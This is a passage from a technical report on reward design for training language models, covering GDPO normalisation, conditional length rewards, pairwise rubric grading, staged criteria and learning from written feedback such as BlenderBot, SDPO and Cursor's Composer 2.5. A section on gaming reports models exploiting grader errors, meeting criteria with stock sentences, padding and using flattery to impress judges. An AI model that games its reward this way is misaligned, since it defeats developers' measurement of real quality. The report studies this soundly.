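A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also erases differences that the rubric had recorded.

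Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth 1 point each, and the policy writes two answers. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the rewards are 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer meets both criteria, the rewards are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so meeting both criteria gives the better answer the same advantage as meeting one.

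Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identified this problem at NVIDIA and proposed calculating a separate advantage for each reward before adding them up. Their method then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The results before that last step are:

| Rewards of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
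|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Leaving out the division looks like a simpler solution, and according to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 does leave it out, for a different reason. It worked badly in their tests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format, and averaged the results of five runs:

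| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's advantage was smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model, at 40.9% accuracy against 39.2% for GRPO. On mathematics, the larger models were sometimes slightly more accurate when trained with GRPO, though GDPO kept more of their answers within the length limit. The researchers overstate a generally good record when they call GDPO consistently better.

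GDPO also can't break the tie between the two bicarbonate answers. If they are the only two in the group, the dose contributes 0.71 in favour of A, and the calculation and explanation together contribute 0.71 in favour of B. GDPO also fails in an example where Liu and colleagues believe it would succeed. Two answers meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO's separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first criterion, and the same numbers with the signs reversed for the second. GDPO preserves how far apart two answers are, but it still adds the criteria together, so these advantages cancel out and it provides no training signal either.

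For rubrics, separate normalisation also gives more influence to criteria on which nearly all the answers get the same verdict, because it divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, a criterion that only one answer meets counts about twice as much as an equally weighted one that half of them meet. That may be useful, since rare successes are worth learning from, but the weights in training are no longer the ones the expert chose.

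NVIDIA released versions of GDPO for TRL and verl, so small teams can use it without writing their own software. *APE* (2026), on prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), on search agents, both use GDPO.

### When the easy criterion wins

Weights can also fail because a model learns the easy criteria first. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, and correctness fell at first. In a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers by less than two percentage points.

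What did work was a condition. The model got the length reward only if the answer was also correct. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a test of 30 hard problems:

| Length reward | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short, correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

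Before this training, the model got 55.4% right, and 85.6% of its answers were too long. With GDPO and the condition, its answers became more concise without losing accuracy. The test is small, but the result supports using conditions like Llama 2's switch and the rule that Meta's researchers proposed for heart reactions.

A condition also puts A ahead of B in the bicarbonate example. If the calculation and the explanation count only when the answer gives a safe dose, A keeps its 0.66 and B drops to 0.31. Somebody still has to decide which criteria should be conditional. If every criterion depended on every other, an answer would get either full marks or nothing, and the policy would have little to learn from on hard prompts.

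### Comparing in pairs or adding criteria in stages

Alibaba's Qwen application team compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a grader can't apply an absolute standard consistently across prompts and criteria, and that comparing two answers is easier. Their system has a language model list the differences between two answers, write weighted criteria about those differences, and mark each criterion from −2 to 2 depending on which answer is better and by how much. Software outside the model then calculates the weighted average of these marks.

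Suppose the model rates A 2 points better for giving the safe dose, B 1 point better for its calculation and 1 point better for its explanation, and the warnings equal. With the same weights as before, the result is (2 × 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.3)/2.9, or 0.34 in A's favour. The tie disappears because the verdicts now include how much better one answer is. Comparing all pairs among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it, and each answer still ends up with one number.

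*RubricBench* forbids writing criteria after reading the answers, but Jia and colleagues think this is necessary because nobody can predict which qualities will separate two essays. To limit the risk of bias, they have the model follow a general guide to writing rubrics, which they refined by testing edits against about 2,000 human preference comparisons. The system did better than leading single-score reward models on four benchmarks. But they kept an edit to the guide if it helped predict which answer people had chosen, so the criteria still depend on the single verdicts used by earlier methods. The criteria also change from pair to pair, so a developer can inspect any one comparison more easily than the standard as a whole.

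*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ant International, keeps the scores for individual answers but doesn't use them all at once. A model scores answers on 15 qualities, and training starts with the hardest to improve, such as creativity and reasoning. Another quality is added when the scores on the current ones stabilize or a time limit runs out, and the earlier ones stay in the reward.

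Their reward also gives more weight to whichever qualities score lowest. If an answer scores 0.9 on one quality and 0.2 on another, a plain average gives 0.55, but their formula gives 0.43. An answer that scores 0.55 on both still gets 0.55, so training pushes the policy to fix its weak points.

After training on all 15 qualities, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 44.8 on 16 held-out measures, 5.5 points more than with the best rival method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its best rival by almost as much. These are large improvements, though the models are small and an AI judge scored the results. Somebody also has to decide the order and timing of the criteria, which a rubric with weights alone doesn't specify.

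### Gaming, grading errors and cost

When a grader records a separate verdict on each criterion, a developer can see if fewer answers give the safe dose even as the average reward rises. The developer can then change the weights without collecting new judgements. OpenAI gives this as a main reason for its rules, since human labels go out of date whenever the safety policy changes, while a rule takes minutes to rewrite. A company gets these benefits even if the model trains on one number, but not if it asks the grader for a single overall mark.

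The bicarbonate rubric contains an error that a reader can catch. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns points by avoiding the mistake, but the published criterion on correcting the acidity too fast begins "Does not mention the risks". A grader that applied this literally would give an answer 0.9 points for leaving out the warning. Anyone who reads the criterion can fix it in a few seconds, but if a reward model had learned the same mistake from thousands of labels, there would be no sentence to correct.

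Rubrics written by models often have faults. *C2* (2026) sorts these into missing requirements, irrelevant criteria, criteria that contradict each other, and criteria that demand too much. Its method for training a better rubric writer reduced most of these problems, but the share of rubrics that demanded too much rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

The grader makes mistakes too. On OpenAI's safety propositions, the smallest grader was right 43.8% of the time and the largest 93.6%. If its errors were independent, the largest would get all seven criteria of a typical rubric right only 63% of the time. Graders have improved a great deal since 2024, but a policy in training produces more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so it doesn't encounter the grader's errors at random.

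A model can also game a rubric when the grader makes no mistakes. A stock sentence can meet the criterion about warnings, and padding doesn't lower a weighted sum unless a criterion mentions it. Moonshot's ban on opening with praise looks like a response to this, because flattery is an easy way to impress a judge. Each such ban covers one trick that somebody has already noticed. A learned reward model can penalise faults that nobody listed, but it can also reward unwanted features. OpenAI combines rules for what it can state precisely with human preferences for qualities such as style.

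Cost limits how much of the rubric writing people can do themselves. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent about 150 hours on the rubrics even though language models had written the first drafts. At $180 a rubric, as in the earlier example, rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would have cost about $3.6 million. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones in that study, but only when the model was given a reference answer, and someone has to write or check those answers too.

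## Training on written feedback, from BlenderBot to 2026

Someone who has read an answer can say what is wrong with it, and often how to fix it, whereas an expert writing a rubric has to guess what might go wrong. Developers usually simplify readers' comments before training. NVIDIA extracted yes/no principles from its annotators' comments, and Arena counts even a detailed message about an agent's mistakes as one complaint.

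Researchers have also trained models on written feedback itself, in several ways, since 2022. But there seems to be no public account of a commercial chatbot that learned directly from its users' comments. The closest case is Cursor's coding assistant, Composer 2.5, which learned from written hints that came from Cursor rather than from users.

### What Meta asked BlenderBot's users

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta (2022) said it wanted to collect feedback that other researchers could use too. If a user gave a reply a thumbs-down, the site asked whether it was off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or bad for some other reason. The user could then explain the problem in a text box, and the chatbot would try to recover.

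Meta had already tested different kinds of feedback with paid crowdworkers. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), the workers talked to several chatbots and judged every reply. When a reply was bad, the worker commented on it, then supplied a better search query, marked the search results the chatbot should have used, or wrote a better reply. Corrections to a particular step, such as the search query, helped more than comments or good/bad labels. Meta used corrections of this kind, which were replacement texts rather than comments, to train BlenderBot 3. A public chatbot therefore did learn from richer feedback that was never reduced to a score.

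Comments were harder to use. The researchers trained a chatbot to predict the comment that followed a bad reply, using special markers to separate this task from ordinary conversation. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, tried a similar method at Meta and found that it made the chatbot worse, which suggests that learning to predict complaints doesn't teach a model to avoid them. On new topics, the chatbot's replies overlapped less with human-written ones, and the overlap score fell from 15.3 to 13.7.

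### BlenderBot 3x left the comments out

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) studied about 228,000 public conversations from the first 15 weeks. Thirty-one percent of users reacted to at least one reply, but only about 4.5% of replies got a reaction, and roughly half of those reactions were thumbs-down. The text box appeared only after a thumbs-down, so at most about 2.2% of replies received a comment.

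Meta used this data to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, but left out the comments. It also reduced the reasons users had picked from the list to a label of good or bad, and trained a reward model on these labels, along with crowdworkers' judgements and safety data. Meta then used the reward model to sort the chatbot's past replies, and trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones, with a loss function that made the wording of the bad ones less likely. In this report's terms, the reduction happened at point 2, the stored label.

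The result was still a clear improvement. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In 957 public conversations with the new version, 3.47% of replies got a thumbs-up, compared with 2.12% before, and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. The list of reasons also made it possible to compare the types of complaint. Users flagged fewer replies as off topic but slightly more as nonsensical, although these numbers are too small to mean much.

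BlenderBot did not last as a product. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reports that Meta had to defend it within days of its launch because of occasional antisemitic replies. Meta released the users' comments to researchers with the rest of the data. ParlAI, the chatbot's code library, has been read-only since November 2023. Meta's later chatbots were built on Llama, and for Llama 3 the company's annotators edited answers.

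### Rewriting an answer in response to a comment

A comment can also lead to a better answer, which then serves as a training example. Shi and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to recognise good replies and a "reply corrector" to turn a bad reply and a comment into a better reply.
2. The classifier labelled all the replies that nobody had rated.
3. The corrector wrote 60 new versions of each bad reply, and the classifier picked the one it rated most likely to be good.
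4. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the good replies and the corrected ones.

In their example, a user is talking about fruit when the chatbot changes the subject. The user objects and suggests discussing fruit drinks, so a good correction might say that watermelon is great in drinks. Other comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply was bad but not what to say instead. The researchers kept only about 62% of cases, those where the comment seemed specific enough to act on.

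The comment's content reaches the chatbot through the new reply, but a single score still determines which version of that reply the chatbot learns from. The score does less damage here than in ordinary RLHF because all 60 versions already reflect the comment.

Crowdworkers rated 33.2% of the original chatbot's replies as good. Training on human-written corrections raised this to 39.4%, and the full method reached 41.9%, or 45.5% when the chatbot also learned to avoid bad replies. The comments account for only part of the gain, because the method also added replies the classifier had labelled good. The researchers tested the method on a smaller, older chatbot using crowdworkers' conversations, and assumed that every bad reply would get a comment.

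Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested a similar method on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important fault in each summary, a GPT-3 model wrote five new versions, and the same model judged which one best reflected the comment. People then compared the new versions with the originals:

| New version | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main fault |
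|---|---|---|
| Written without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five written with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

About half of the improvement came from just asking the model to try again. The comments did help it fix the right fault, but even the best method missed that fault more than 40% of the time.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on 5,000 of the chosen rewrites. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on summaries that annotators had written. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Picking the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on comparisons worked better than any of this training. Combining that reward model with the model trained on rewrites did best, at 50.8%, so comments did add something to comparisons.

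Anthropic applied the same idea in *Constitutional AI*, where a model criticised its own answers, rewrote them and then trained on the rewrites. Anthropic said in 2023 that it used this method for Claude, its commercial chatbot, so a product has probably learned from written criticism in this way. However, the criticism came from a model applying Anthropic's principles, not from people commenting on answers.

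### Putting the feedback into the training text

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a bad answer and a better one in the same training text, whereas rewriting discards the bad one. If the prompt asked for an explanation of neural networks for a six-year-old, the text would contain the prompt, then "a bad answer is" followed by an answer full of jargon, then "a good answer is" followed by a simple explanation.

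The model learns to predict the answers, but not the descriptions of them. Because it reads the bad answer before producing the good one, it can learn what makes the good one better. The two answers are often similar, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier words at random to discourage the model from copying. After training, the prompt includes the description of a good answer. SteerLM worked similarly, but used numerical ratings as its descriptions.

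The description could be any comment, such as "this answer uses words a child won't know". In their experiments, however, Liu and colleagues generated the descriptions from templates, using existing ratings and comparisons, so the descriptions carried no more information than a chosen/rejected pair.

People preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to those from standard RLHF by 45.3% to 30.8%, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The gap was widest for coverage of the post, at 49.2% to 28.9%, and narrowest for accuracy, at 38.7% to 31.8%. These results support a different way of training on comparisons, at least in small models from 2023, but they don't show whether real comments would have added anything.

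### A model that teaches itself

A newer method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses the feedback to identify which words of an answer were wrong (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*). Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher sees the feedback.

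1. The student answers a prompt.
2. Feedback arrives, such as an error message or a comment.
3. The teacher reads the prompt and the feedback, then goes through the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For each token, the signal is

ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

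A positive number makes the token more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The student's input never includes the feedback, so the student learns to give the better answer without it.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." In Python, `range` stops just before its second number, so the only mistake is the `+ 1`.

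Suppose the model made four attempts and one of them passed. With a single reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, and a simple version of GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt a signal of −0.25. The probabilities below are invented to show the difference:

| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO signal | Single-reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
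| `return` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `range` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` after `n` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.25 |
| `)` instead of `+` | 0.08 | 0.88 | +2.40 | None |

The single reward penalises `return` and `range` as much as the mistake. This should even out over many attempts, because those tokens also appear in correct answers, but that takes a lot of data. SDPO leaves those tokens alone, lowers the probability of the plus sign and raises that of the bracket that should have replaced it, which the model never wrote. If all four attempts had failed, the single reward would have given no signal, while SDPO could still have learned from the feedback.

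SDPO adds little computing time because the teacher only scores an existing answer, which is much faster than writing a new one. The teacher changes more slowly than the student to keep training stable. Training also doesn't push the teacher towards the student, because the teacher could then learn to ignore the feedback.

### Results in 2026

Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. The trained model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% for a model trained with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. Larger models, which are better at using feedback in a prompt, gained more.

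The researchers also tried SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the model was told only whether it was right. They gave the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts as feedback. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy and GRPO averaged 66.6%. SDPO did better in seven of the ten comparisons, but about two thirds of the average gain came from one, in which a model called Olmo answered chemistry questions. The programming result is therefore better evidence for SDPO than this average.

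*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method closer to rewriting. The model makes a second attempt after receiving feedback, and training makes its first attempts more like the second. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses written feedback over several turns and is compared with SDPO on the same budget of answers and feedback. GPT-4o wrote the feedback for that comparison.

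The feedback in these experiments came from software or other models. The experiments show that a language model can learn a lot from text about its mistakes, but they don't test how well it learns from the vague, contradictory or mistaken comments that people write.

### Cursor's Composer 2.5

Cursor used self-distillation to train a coding model that it then sold. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single reward at the end gives little information about which of hundreds of steps went wrong. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) points out that the model may then change behaviour that was fine.

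Suppose Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message, carries on and finishes the task, so the mistake barely affects its reward. To correct the mistake, Cursor inserts a hint just before it, listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and the real ones higher probabilities. Cursor then trains the model to match these probabilities without the hint, for that step only.

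Cursor says it used this method for many kinds of behaviour, from coding style to how Composer communicates with users. The text hints never become scores themselves, but they supplement the single score, because Cursor also kept the ordinary reward for the whole task.

This is the clearest company statement that a released model learned directly from written feedback on particular mistakes. Cursor doesn't say whether people or software wrote the hints, and it doesn't describe using comments from customers. When it trains Composer on real use, Cursor turns billions of tokens of interactions into "reward signals", so a programmer's explanation of what Composer did wrong may still affect training only as part of a numerical reward.

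The benefit is also unclear. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at a fraction of the price. But Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and published no comparison of training with and without the hints. One model is also not enough to show that the method has lasted.

### Is a comment worth more than a click?

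A comment can contain much more information than a comparison. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, the answer to a yes/no question. Suppose a 20-line program has exactly one mistake, which could be on any line and of any of eight kinds. A comment that identifies the line and the kind of mistake picks out one of 160 possibilities, which is worth just over seven bits.

The extra information needn't cost seven times as much, because the annotator has to read the program either way. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000, or $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts, which covered a comparison, a comment and a human-written summary for each post, as well as their human evaluations.

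Ordinary users' comments are scarce and often unreliable. Around 30% of the participants in the BlenderBot 3 study tried to provoke the chatbot or sent toxic messages. Even sincere complaints can be hard to interpret. Crowdworkers rated as good 53% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical and 38% of those flagged as off topic. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user reactions was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on 23,000 crowdworker labels was 88.8% accurate.

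Comments can also be much less informative in public use than in a study. Giving Shi and colleagues' classifier the user's next message raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95% on crowdworkers' conversations, but only from 56.6% to 59.7% on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier hadn't been trained on such conversations, which may explain some of the difference, but real users also often carried on without saying what was wrong.

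A false comment could do more harm than a mistaken thumbs-down. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the teacher model accepts the correction, it will make "Sydney" more likely, and the student model will learn to give that answer even without the comment. Programming avoids much of this problem because a computer can produce an error message for every failed attempt, and these messages are rarely wrong and never hostile. This helps explain why the method reached a coding assistant first.

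Models have become much better at using comments. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time. By 2026, a model with 8 billion parameters could learn from error messages in competitive programming.

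It is still hard to tell which methods work best. Developers usually have to train a whole model and judge its answers to test a way of learning from comments, although NVIDIA's test of written reasons needed only a reward model. The other studies used different models, tasks and measures, from word overlap to programming tests. A lab that wanted to replace its comparisons with comments would have to run its own trial and pay for both kinds of feedback during the trial.
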